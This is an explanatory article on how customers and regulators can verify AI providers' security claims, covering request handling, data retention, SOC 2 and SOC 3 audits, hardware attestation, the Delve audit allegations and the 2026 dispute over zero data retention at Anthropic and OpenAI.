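# Proving security claims about AI services to customers and regulators

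## How AI providers process a request, and what they promise about it

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to large language models over the internet. According to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of such services, few organizations have the chips, data and engineers to run large models themselves. Most customers therefore send their text to a provider's servers and rely on the provider's statements about how long it keeps the text, who can read it and which model wrote the answer. Security assurance means giving customers and regulators reasons to believe these statements. Those reasons range from a line in a contract to a cryptographic proof, and people disagree about which promises should need stronger evidence such as a proof.

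The serving system, which engineers also call inference infrastructure, consists of the servers, chips and software that receive requests, run a trained model on them and return answers. The operator is whoever runs the servers, which may be the AI company, the cloud host that rents it machines, or both.

### The path of one request

Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI assistant whether a new drug is safe for a particular patient. The hospital's application combines the question with standing instructions and passages from the patient's record to form the prompt. Before the prompt reaches the AI company, the people who could read or alter it are the hospital's staff, the software firm that built the application, and any reseller that relays the traffic. Zhou and colleagues note that a customer who buys through a reseller also cannot verify which model answers unless somebody adds a mechanism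 for it.

The application encrypts the prompt before sending it, so someone tapping the hospital's network would see scrambled data. The first machine to decrypt it may not belong to the AI company. OpenAI lists Cloudflare, whose data centers around the world receive traffic for other companies, among the outside firms that process its customers' data. For requests to OpenAI's dedicated US and European addresses, OpenAI says Cloudflare decrypts them inside the chosen region. Cloudflare's administrators, and anyone who broke into its systems, could therefore in principle see the question about the patient.

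Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes two servers in the company's system where the text has to be readable. The API server turns the prompt into tokens (the word fragments that a model computes with) and runs most of the logic around the request. The inference server runs the model on specialized chips. Unless some control prevents it, an engineer with administrator rights on either machine, or an intruder who has stolen those rights, could read the prompt or change the answer.

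A load balancer, the software that picks a machine for each request, sits in front of the inference servers, and its choice can affect the answer. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and through several clouds. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes a routing bug that at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Because the routing was "sticky", a user who landed on a wrong server tended to go back to it. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server, and they got worse answers without being able to see why.

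The chosen server usually sits in another company's data center. OpenAI lists six cloud hosts: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras. A host controls the physical machine and often the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily inspect the memory of everything running on it. Anthropic acknowledges that, for now, it relies on its compute providers to secure both the machine and the hypervisor. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, if the hospital buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages on its own cloud, the cloud company is the data processor, the firm legally responsible for handling the data on the customer's behalf. The hospital then has to read Amazon's or Google's promises instead of Anthropic's.

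The patient's data shares a server with other customers' data, because the server processes many requests together and keeps a cache. The cache holds intermediate results from the opening of a prompt, so that a later request with the same opening takes less computation. OpenAI caches numbers rather than the original words, may keep them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, and promises not to share caches across organizations. Organizations are defined by OpenAI account, so if a software vendor serves dozens of hospitals through one account, the hospitals count as a single organization. OpenAI offers a setting that separates the cache by end customer, which helps prevent one hospital from finding out what another has sent, but the vendor has to use it.

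Safety filters, most of them smaller models, also scan the text for signs of misuse. A doctor's question about lethal doses could plausibly trigger one. OpenAI may pass samples of flagged content to contractors, and it lists TaskUs and Accenture as firms that moderate content from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. If the assistant can call outside services, part of the prompt may go to a third party, whose own retention policy then applies. OpenAI excludes live web search from the agreement it signs with customers who handle US health records.

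OpenAI by default keeps prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic deletes API data within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, with exceptions. For example, when its usage policy is violated, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven. Both companies keep data longer where the law requires it, and a judge can order a company to hand over existing records or stop deleting them. The logs would also be an intruder's best target, because they hold many patients' questions in one place.

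The answer returns along the same path as the prompt, so anyone who could have read or changed the prompt could also read or change the answer.

### What providers promise

AI providers' public promises about how they process requests cover six things: data retention and use, staff access, customer isolation, the identity of the software and model, protection of the model weights, and notice of incidents.

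The promises that get the most attention concern whether providers keep customers' data and how they use it. Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and answers after processing the request. OpenAI restated its version in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). This promise doesn't by itself rule out training, since a company could train on data and then delete it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bar it from training on customer content, and since March 2023 OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in.

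Promises about staff access matter more when data stays on the servers. Anthropic states in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that "by default, no Anthropic personnel can read your retained conversations" with its most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic runs that log, but eligible organizations can request their own audit records.

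Customer isolation means keeping each customer's data and activity out of reach of other customers on shared machines. OpenAI promises this kind of isolation in its statement about caches.

A hospital also wants to know that it is getting the model it pays for, running on the software that the operator describes. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Zhou and colleagues turn this sort of promise into a definition. Let S(x) be the distribution of answers that the service gives to a request x, and M\*(x) the distribution that the contracted model would give. The service keeps its word if

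D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

for every request in the customer's workload, where D is an agreed measure of distance and ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between chips. The bill must also equal the published price for the tokens that the service actually used. A customer who sees only individual answers can detect a breach of neither condition. The definition is indifferent to motive, too, so the routing bug of August 2025 could have broken the first condition although nobody meant to cheat.

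Regulators care about protection of the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, because a thief would have a copy without the provider's filters. In Anthropic's proposed design, the weights stay encrypted until a small trusted program loads them. That program is also the only part of the inference server with access to the user's text, so largely the same mechanism protects both the weights and the text.

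The promise to give notice of incidents is the narrowest. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines a "Security Breach" as a breach of its security that leads to accidental or unlawful destruction or loss, among other harms. Read literally, this excludes a fault that only makes the answers worse. Anthropic published its account of the 2025 bugs voluntarily and said it does not typically share that much detail.

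### What can count as evidence

| Kind of evidence | Who checks | What they check | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's word or contract | Nobody in advance; a court, if a customer sues | Whatever the provider chose to state | After a dispute | The public, or the parties |
| Auditor's report | An accounting firm or certifier that the provider pays | Whether stated controls worked | Usually every year | Customers, under confidentiality; sometimes the public, in short form |
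| Published technical review | Security specialists, usually at the provider's invitation | Design and code of one version | Once, or after big changes | Anyone |
| Hardware attestation with a transparency log | The customer's own software | Which software the machine has loaded | Each new connection | The customer; anyone can read the log |
| Outside testing | Researchers or customers with ordinary access | Answers, response times, other visible behavior | Whenever they like | Whoever the testers tell |
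| Inspection by an authority | A regulator or its appointee | Whatever the law lets it demand | Seldom, often after an incident | The authority, and the public in part |

A contract gives the hospital a remedy if a provider breaks its promises. OpenAI, for example, attaches a data-processing addendum to its services agreement, so breaking a promise in the addendum is a breach of contract. But the hospital can use that remedy only if it learns of the breach, and it has no obvious way to notice that a company kept a prompt it had promised to discard.

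Auditors see more of a company's internal operations. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company's stated controls, such as rules on who may open customer data, worked over a period of time. Companies normally show it only to customers who accept confidentiality terms. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version for wider release, without the test details. OpenAI lists a SOC 2 Type 2 examination and several ISO certificates in *Security & privacy*. The items on such lists don't all carry equal weight. For example, OpenAI presents its entry in a Cloud Security Alliance registry as an evaluation, but the badge for it is labeled "Self-Assessment".

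One advantage of a published review is that it can reveal flaws that embarrass the company that invited it. The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, and found a flaw that could have let a malicious server work out who had sent a request. The flaw affected non-targetability, the requirement that an attacker should not be able to single out one user without trying to compromise the whole system. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* criticizes Meta for the flaw, since the relevant internet standard already required a safeguard. Reviews can also become outdated. For example, Meta issued its design paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, in June 2025 and had reached a third version by October 2026.

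A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates, so that even the operator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded into a machine, and remote attestation is a signed statement, rooted in a chip, that identifies a machine's hardware and software to a remote party. The hospital's application could check that statement and refuse to send the patient's record if it did not recognize the fingerprint. The check depends on the root of trust, the component or key that the rest of the chain assumes is trustworthy. A transparency log is a public, append-only record of approved fingerprints, in which anyone can detect later changes. An operator that wanted to give one customer doctored software would have to publish its fingerprint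 in the log or fail the check.

A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that the program behaves well. The design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) does not prescribe how to check the program's behavior. Providers may publish source code for users to review, or users may rely on an assessor they trust. Attestation therefore needs to be paired with a code review, and it adds assurance that the reviewed code is the code now running.

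Outside testing needs no permission, but it can check only some of a provider's promises. Zhou and colleagues found only one method that a customer can use alone to check a model's identity, which is to compare the service's answers statistically with those of a reference copy. If the weights are secret, the customer has no reference copy and can only look for changes in the service's answers over time.

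On paper, regulators can demand things from AI providers that customers cannot. But none of the seven groups of standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues compared, including the EU's AI Act, required that customers be able to verify which model handled a request. Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI in use in *Beyond Training* and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. The ratings assume that the company cooperates, however, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

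### The question in dispute

Customers' best argument is that they can do little alone. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defenses against a provider, and customers can deploy only six of them without the provider's help. One is the statistical comparison, and the other five disguise parts of the prompt before sending it. The hospital could remove the patient's name, but these methods protect explicit identifiers better than meaning, and an unusual diagnosis can point to a person even without a name. All ten of the cryptographic and hardware protections need the provider to take part. Some people inside the companies accept much of this, including Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argued that technical mechanisms give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but listed software updates, incidents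 and appeals among the unsolved difficulties.

Providers' objections about cost and secrecy vary in strength. Zhou and colleagues cite measurements on NVIDIA's Hopper chips in which confidential computing slowed most queries by less than 7%, which seems bearable. The engineering is probably the larger expense. Anthropic noted that not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, and a company that uses three families of chip has to solve the problem for each. Secrecy is also a concern, since a detailed account of a serving system would interest competitors and attackers. A fingerprint reveals very little, so this objection applies mostly to the code review needed to back it up, and a confidential review by an assessor would partly address it.

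The need to detect misuse is harder to address. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from most customers who previously had zero retention, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Regulated firms objected. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, and in September Anthropic announced a comparable system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Both let customers hold the stored text on infrastructure they control while automated systems search it for patterns and report limited signals. This removes the human reader, but the AI company's software still has to read the text. Customers then need to know what that software does and what it sends back, and attestation and code review could support claims about both.

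Regulators' wishes can also conflict with customers'. An inspector who wants to confirm which computations a company ran may need to repeat some of them, which requires stored prompts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that storage would add roughly 0.01% or less to the cost of running the model. The main obstacle is privacy, since a hospital, for example, wants no record of its patient's question to exist. The paper suggests an exemption under which parties with small amounts of data could simply assert that they comply, but then the only evidence would be their word. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a partial solution in which the company runs the regulator's tests inside a trusted execution environment, and the regulator gets a verifiable result without seeing the weights or any private data. This can show how a model performs on a test, but not what it did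 with last month's requests.

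## SOC audit reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple

Few customers can send their own inspectors into an AI company, so most rely on a report by an accountant who has examined it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports, called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect a customer's own financial accounts. A SOC 2 report covers how a service protects and processes customers' data, so a hospital's security team asks for one before it lets doctors type patient records into an AI assistant.

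### How a SOC 2 examination works

Companies rarely let outsiders see a SOC 2 report, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has put one online. METR's management wrote most of the *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), which contains the auditor's opinion, management's signed assertion, management's description of the system, and a list of criteria with the controls meant to meet them.

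The audit starts with management's description of what the system does, which outside firms it depends on, what its users have been promised and where its boundaries are. The auditor's opinion covers only what is inside those boundaries. METR included the platform on which it runs its tests and left out developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

Management then picks the criteria from one or more of the AICPA's five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely, accurately and only as authorized), confidentiality and privacy. METR chose only security.

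For each criterion in the chosen categories, management lists its controls. A control is a specific rule, setting or routine, such as METR's quarterly review of who has access to which system. The criteria are the same for every company, but each company writes its own controls.

Next the auditor tests the controls, and can do so by asking staff how a control works, watching them carry it out, inspecting the records it leaves, or repeating it independently. If a control runs hundreds of times a year, the auditor checks a sample. To test whether managers approve new access rights, for example, the auditor might take the list of everyone who gained access during the year, pick 25 names and ask for the approval behind each. For an automatic setting, one look at the configuration may be enough, since the software should apply it the same way every time. Asking staff is the weakest test, and *Promises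 of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a feature in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, warns that rushed examinations may rely on it too heavily.

If 2 of the 25 approvals are missing, the auditor records an exception, and management usually adds a reply. The auditor may decide that other controls made up for the failure. Only a serious gap leads to a qualified opinion, which means that the controls fell short in a specific, stated way. A customer who reads only the opinion page will miss the smaller failures, which are listed much further back, next to the tests.

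The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", which is a high standard but not a guarantee. In the April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki equated it with the assurance from an audit of a company's accounts.

### Type 1, Type 2, SOC 3 and ISO certificates

METR's report is a Type 1, in which the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date, here August 1, 2025. The auditor concluded that the controls would meet METR's security commitments if they worked as designed and if Amazon, which hosts the platform, did its part. A Type 2 report covers how the controls worked over a period, often a year. A Type 1 report is almost no evidence for a promise like "staff can't read your data", because it shows only that the company has a sensible plan.

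A SOC 3 report doesn't show which controls the auditor tested, how large the samples were or what went wrong in the tests.

To issue an ISO certificate, a certification body checks whether the way a company manages a subject conforms to an international standard. The certificate normally lasts three years, with lighter checks in between. ISO 27001 covers information security management. ISO 42001, from 2023, covers AI management, including whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and acts on what it finds. Neither standard covers which model answered a particular request, and the certificate itself gives little beyond the scope, the standard and the dates.

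Pawlicki insisted that SOC 2 is not a certification, because each examination covers different criteria and controls and a badge doesn't show the differences. Anthropic blurs this distinction by listing its SOC 2 reports on a help page about its certifications, and OpenAI does so by listing its own under "accreditations".

### What the OpenAI and Anthropic portals offer

Both companies run a trust portal, a website where customers collect security documents.

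| Document | Period or version | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI SOC 2 Type 2 | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, for business products and the API | Customers with a portal account |
| OpenAI ISO 27001 certificate | 2022 version of the standard | Security management for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Anyone |
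| Anthropic SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 | Not stated on its help page | Commercial products | On request through the portal |
| Anthropic ISO 42001 certificate | 2023 version of the standard | AI management | Offered on the portal |
| Apple SOC 3 | May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026 | Security, processing integrity and confidentiality, for setting up servers | Anyone, but most readers may not rely on it |

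OpenAI's *Trust Portal* shows that the previous SOC 2 report covered January to June 2025, so it and the newer report together span eighteen months without a gap. A customer who reads the newer report in December 2026 has no auditor's opinion on the five months since June. Companies often cover such periods with a letter from management, but the letter is only the provider's own claim.

OpenAI's SOC report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, but not processing integrity, the category closest to the promise that customers get the model they pay for. Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, which sent requests to misconfigured servers, is the kind of failure that processing integrity covers. An auditor could give a clean opinion on the other four categories while a service gave degraded answers for weeks.

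The scope of a SOC report needs to be checked for each product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, lists eight business products, including the API, the programming assistant Codex and ChatGPT for Healthcare, but not the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI does include consumer products in its ISO 42001 management system, but that standard concerns how the company manages AI, and individual users get no SOC 2 opinion on who can read their conversations.

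OpenAI's pages also differ on whether its ISO 27001 certificate covers ChatGPT for Healthcare. The status page marks the product as in scope for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 (a privacy standard), while the security page lists only the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu for the two ISO certificates. One page may be older. A hospital should go by the scope printed on the certificate.

Anthropic publishes less about its SOC 2 reports. Its help page lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products but does not give periods or criteria. Readers can get copies through the portal. Anthropic does name the body that issued its ISO 42001 certificate, Schellman Compliance, and the body that accredits Schellman, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, so an outsider with doubts about the certificate can contact either one.

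SOC 2 reports come with confidentiality terms, even when another company passes them on. Salesforce shares OpenAI's report with its own customers through its *SOC 2 Report* page, which requires anyone who opens it to accept a binding agreement on behalf of their employer. A hospital's security officer can therefore read the exceptions but may not be free to discuss them with patients or journalists. People without an account can see the ISO 27001 certificate, the list of products and a self-assessment. The self-assessment form, described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI*, is a set of questions that the provider answers yes, no or not applicable, with space to justify each answer.

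### Apple's report on Private Cloud Compute

Apple publishes SOC 3 reports on Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Each report covers twelve months, and Apple issues a new one every quarter. Apple's page dated July 20, 2026 lists four reports. The newest covers May 2025 to April 2026, and the auditor signed it on June 25, 2026.

Although the report's name suggests a broader scope, the auditor examined only the "provisioning system", the process by which a new server qualifies for a cryptographic certificate. Users' devices encrypt requests to servers that hold these certificates, so anyone who could get one for a tampered-with server would be well placed to read what people send.

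According to Apple, thousands of servers may go through one signing session, which it calls a ceremony. A software toolkit runs five checks on each server, including whether it is genuine Apple hardware, whether it is unaltered since it left the factory, and whether the fingerprint of its software matches an approved value in the public transparency log. A server that fails any check gets no certificate. Staff from three separate teams must take part, and the key that signs the certificates stays offline. The toolkit also checks that the signing hardware has issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

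An auditor is useful here because an iPhone can verify a signature but cannot determine who was in the room when somebody used the signing key, or whether one person could have used it alone. Someone has to watch the ceremony and review its records. The auditor concluded that the controls worked well enough throughout the twelve months to give reasonable assurance that Apple kept its commitments on security, processing integrity and confidentiality.

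A SOC report's exclusions matter as much as the auditor's opinion. Apple's auditor did not examine physical security at the Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC buildings that house some of the servers. Apple's description assumes that these firms approve each person's access, cancel it within 24 hours of a departure being recorded, and normally keep camera footage for 90 days. Apple reads the firms' own SOC reports once a year, so assurance about physical security there depends on other auditors' work. METR's report excludes Amazon in the same way. If OpenAI's report does the same for its cloud hosts, a customer who wants assurance about the whole service also needs a report for each host.

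The auditor also gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on Apple's wider program for managing cyber risk. Apple's description leaves out the devices, the accuracy of answers, and requests that go to ChatGPT. "Processing integrity" here mostly means that Apple issues certificates correctly. It doesn't cover whether the model's answer is right or whether the intended model wrote it.

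The scope of the confidentiality part is less clear. Apple's commitments include keeping a user's data on a server only for as long as the request takes, and preventing anyone from running administrative commands on a server while it handles users' data. The auditor probably checked that the servers received the approved software, but not that the software deletes the data, because Apple states that the report's main purpose is to describe the controls that keep the servers' hardware, firmware and operating system in line with its published policies. If so, the claim that the software deletes the data rests on Apple's design and on whoever inspects the code. A more generous reading is that the clean opinion is evidence for both commitments. A list of the auditor's tests would settle the question, but a SOC 3 report omits it.

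*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes Apple's later extension of the system to Google's cloud, with protections that Apple planned to phase in during a preview in the summer of 2026. The auditor's opinion does not cover this extension, because the audited period ended in April and the audited system runs on Apple's own chips.

A notice on the first page also limits who can rely on the report. The auditor wrote it for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of a program that lends special iPhones to security researchers. Anyone can download it, but other readers who continue past the notice agree that they may not rely on the report, that the firm owes them no duty, and that they will cover any losses their use of it causes the firm. An accounting firm has an obvious reason to limit its liability, but these terms leave an ordinary iPhone owner with some evidence about Apple's conduct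 and no basis for a claim if the report is wrong.

### What an opinion shows about staff access and customer isolation

SOC 2 works best for checking staff access, because access rules leave records of requests, approvals, account closure dates and quarterly reviews. An auditor can compare the list of people who left the company with the list of closed accounts to see whether anyone kept access. If a company has written access controls but doesn't follow them, a Type 2 examination has a good chance of exposing that.

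Rare failures are another matter. Suppose a control fails in a fraction p of cases, and the auditor checks n cases at random. The chance that every checked case looks fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 25 cases has a 7% chance of containing no failures if a control fails one time in ten, and a 78% chance if it fails one time in a hundred. If one of 500 approvals is improper, a sample of 25 has a 5% chance of including it. That is acceptable for judging whether a company generally manages access well. It is a poor test of the claim that "no employee can read your conversations", because one engineer with the wrong access rights would make that claim false.

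Tests of the approval process also don't show what engineers do with legitimate access. An engineer whose manager properly approved administrator rights passes every such test and can still read whatever those rights allow. A log of what the engineer opened would help if the company lists it as a control and the auditor tests it.

The wording of the commitments also limits what a SOC report can prove. One of METR's security commitments reads, in full, "Use of data retention and data disposal." Almost any practice would satisfy that, whether METR keeps data for a day or for ten years. METR is a small organization and its report is a first step, but any company that commissions a SOC report can word its commitments as loosely. The auditor compares practice with the commitments management chose to write down, which may be weaker than the promises in a sales brochure. A hospital that needs a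 30-day limit should check that the report includes it.

Customer isolation leaves fewer records to sample. To test OpenAI's promise not to share caches across organizations, an auditor could inspect the setting that separates them, watch a trial with two accounts, and check that a second engineer approved each change to the relevant code. The setting and the trial are decent evidence that the caches were separate on the day of the test. The approvals show that somebody looked at the code but don't show that it was correct. For example, the load-balancing change that made Anthropic's routing bug much worse was routine, and an auditor could have found all its records in order.

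Auditors also assume that customers take some security measures themselves. Apple's report lists one, keeping devices up to date. Similarly, a software vendor that serves many hospitals through one OpenAI account must switch on separate caches. If it doesn't, a clean audit opinion on OpenAI gives those hospitals no protection.

### The allegations against Delve

The discussion so far assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous author on Substack accused Delve, a start-up that sells help with SOC 2 and other compliance work, of arranging reports for audit work that nobody had done. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the author alleged that the company, valued at $300 million, produced identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and passed the certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in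 Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that audit firms rubber-stamped what they received.

Delve denies the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the founders, Kaushik and Kocalar, posted a video on April 3 blaming "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its program, which Kocalar described as "parting ways". Several clients, including the AI start-ups Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These departures don't prove the allegations, since clients would want to distance themselves from a company with a damaged reputation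 either way.

The template defense plausibly explains similar descriptions, since every SOC 2 report uses the same criteria and young software companies often run on the same few clouds with the same tools. Identical test results for different companies would be much harder to explain.

Accountants had worried about this business before the Delve posts appeared. In the February 2026 feature about fast and easy reports, examiners complained of software vendors that promise a SOC 2 report within weeks or even hours and steer clients to small accounting firms that sign in bulk. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a source would be identical apart from the client's logo. Schellman sells slower and presumably more expensive examinations, so O'Brien has a commercial interest here. Still, the AICPA soon took a similar position. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA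 guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. According to the alert, a firm breaches professional standards if it doesn't tailor its examinations to each client, so that risk assessments, sample sizes and tests come out identical.

The case matters to users of AI because the AI company is only one of the companies they depend on. The hospital usually reaches the model through an application firm, often a young one that needs a SOC 2 report quickly to win its first large customers. That firm's report has the same label as OpenAI's, so a buyer who checks only that a SOC 2 report exists learns nothing about who did the testing. IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed reports may then be liable.

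### The defense of SOC reports

Defenders of SOC reports point first to the auditor's independence. In the US, state law allows only licensed accountants to perform these examinations, and they must be independent of the company they examine. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains how this requirement applies when a software vendor acts as an intermediary between auditor and client. The vendor may not in effect control the audit fee. A deadline set without regard to the auditor's judgment, or a contract that makes the auditor pay for access to evidence, can threaten independence or compliance with the standards. An auditor who can't remove a significant threat must decline the work or stop. The AI company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for their financial audits, and some auditors paid this way have been dishonest. But auditors who break the rules risk losing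 their licenses.

Other accountants also review the firms that issue SOC reports. According to the New York State Education Department (2026), a 2017 change in the law requires every firm in the state that does this kind of work to take part in peer review, including small firms, which had been exempt. The AICPA now tells reviewers who see warning signs to compare several of a firm's SOC 2 examinations, often about five, which should catch copied reports. But peer review is slow and covers only firms that have enrolled. Pawlicki says firms that haven't enrolled are breaking state law, but that helps customers only once someone enforces it.

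Repeated examinations are probably stronger evidence than any single one. An auditor who returns every year asks for new records and can check whether the company fixed last year's exceptions. To hide a bad practice, a company would have to falsify its records for as long as the examinations continued. Apple's twelve-month periods overlap, so most months fall within more than one report. By contrast, an invited code review covers only one version of the software.

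Auditors answer to state boards and to their professional code. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, pointed out that an audit firm can also be liable for false claims that a vendor makes on its behalf, if the firm endorses them. But auditors' liability is narrow, because mostly only the client and the readers named in the report can hold them to account. Apple's notice is an example of how firmly an audit firm can exclude everyone else.

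Comparability is the weakest of the usual arguments for SOC reports, because two reports with the same name and dates may cover almost entirely different subjects. IBM's SOC 3 report on its cloud infrastructure covers the same twelve months as Apple's, but the two share only one category. IBM's covers security and availability, while OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers those two plus confidentiality and privacy. A common set of criteria still helps a lot when a security team has to review fifty vendors, because the team can read every report in the same order.

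Defenders of SOC reports could stress more that some promises have no better evidence available. No cryptographic fingerprint can show that a departing employee lost access the same day, that three teams attended a ceremony, or that somebody followed up an incident. For promises about people and procedures, a Type 2 report with its exceptions attached is good evidence, and customers are right to ask for it. Large customers could ask for more than they now get: written commitments on the retention period and the limits on staff access, and an audit that covers processing integrity. OpenAI and Anthropic could also follow Apple and publish a SOC 3 report, which neither includes in its public list of credentials. A yearly sample of records, however honest the auditor, is the wrong way to prove that staff are technically unable to read a request or that a particular model wrote the answer.

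## Zero data retention at Anthropic and OpenAI

Hospitals, banks and law firms ask for zero data retention so that the provider keeps no data that its staff could look up later or an intruder could steal. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about whether they could still offer it for their most capable models.

### Who could get it, and for what

OpenAI offers zero data retention to approved API customers. They apply through its sales team, accept additional requirements, and can then turn it on for the whole organization or for individual projects. Consumer ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones such as Plus and Pro, don't qualify, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

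Approval covers only some features. A hospital that sends a question through the ordinary text interface is covered. If its developers upload patient files for later use, run a batch of records overnight or fine-tune a model on them, OpenAI may keep that material until someone deletes it, even with zero retention switched on. Some covered features also hold data briefly. For example, OpenAI keeps spoken answers for an hour and the results of long background jobs for about ten minutes.

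Suspected child sexual abuse material is an exception under every setting. OpenAI scans the images and files customers upload and keeps any image its filter flags so that a person can review it. US law requires AI providers to report apparent abuse material, so Anthropic can hardly promise to keep nothing either. The exception is narrow, but if a pediatric clinic uploads medical photographs, a reviewer at OpenAI could see one because of a false alarm.

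OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. That customer would move to one of two fallbacks, Private Retention or Safety Retention.

| Arrangement at OpenAI | Stored text and its location | Who may read it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts and answers in OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Filters; human reviewers |
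| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the abuse logs, though features can still save data | Depends on the feature |
| Zero Data Retention | None in the abuse logs or, for covered features, anywhere else beyond the brief exceptions | Nobody |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted records in the customer's own storage | An automated monitor; the customer |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | An automated monitor; people only where the law requires it |
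| Safety Retention | Text that OpenAI's filters flag, held by OpenAI | Human reviewers |

OpenAI says it will impose Safety Retention only if that is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It attaches no such condition to Private Retention. A customer that chose OpenAI for its zero retention could therefore receive a letter ending zero retention for the newest model, under terms the customer had already accepted.

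Anthropic applies zero retention to workspaces, which are divisions of an API account, and to Claude Code in enterprise accounts. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds offer Claude with similar settings. Claude's chat app for enterprises has always kept conversations under the standard terms, so a hospital whose doctors use the app never had zero retention for those conversations and did not lose it in 2026.

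### The court order of 2025

A lawsuit had already shown why the difference between 30-day and zero data retention matters. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and its lawyers wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had told users. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. These included chats that users had erased and API data that OpenAI would normally have removed after 30 days.

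OpenAI said that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not cover API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of their requests to preserve. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI continued to hold the data it had set aside in the preceding months.

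The order overrode ordinary deletion promises for more than four months, and customers who had relied on them could do little about it. Zero-retention promises held up better, but the public evidence that OpenAI had nothing to preserve for zero-retention customers was OpenAI's own statement.

### How the 2026 dispute unfolded

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day the company released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Prompts and answers for both models must be stored for at least 30 days, wherever the customer buys access. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud company keeps the stored text. Mythos and Fable share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists both, with their successors, as models whose capabilities create enough risk to need special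 handling.

Zero-retention customers could keep using older models on the old terms. To use a covered model, they had to turn on retention in at least one workspace, so Anthropic did not start logging them without their knowledge. They could leave their other workspaces unchanged. But a bank whose own rules forbade retention now could not use Anthropic's best generally available model.

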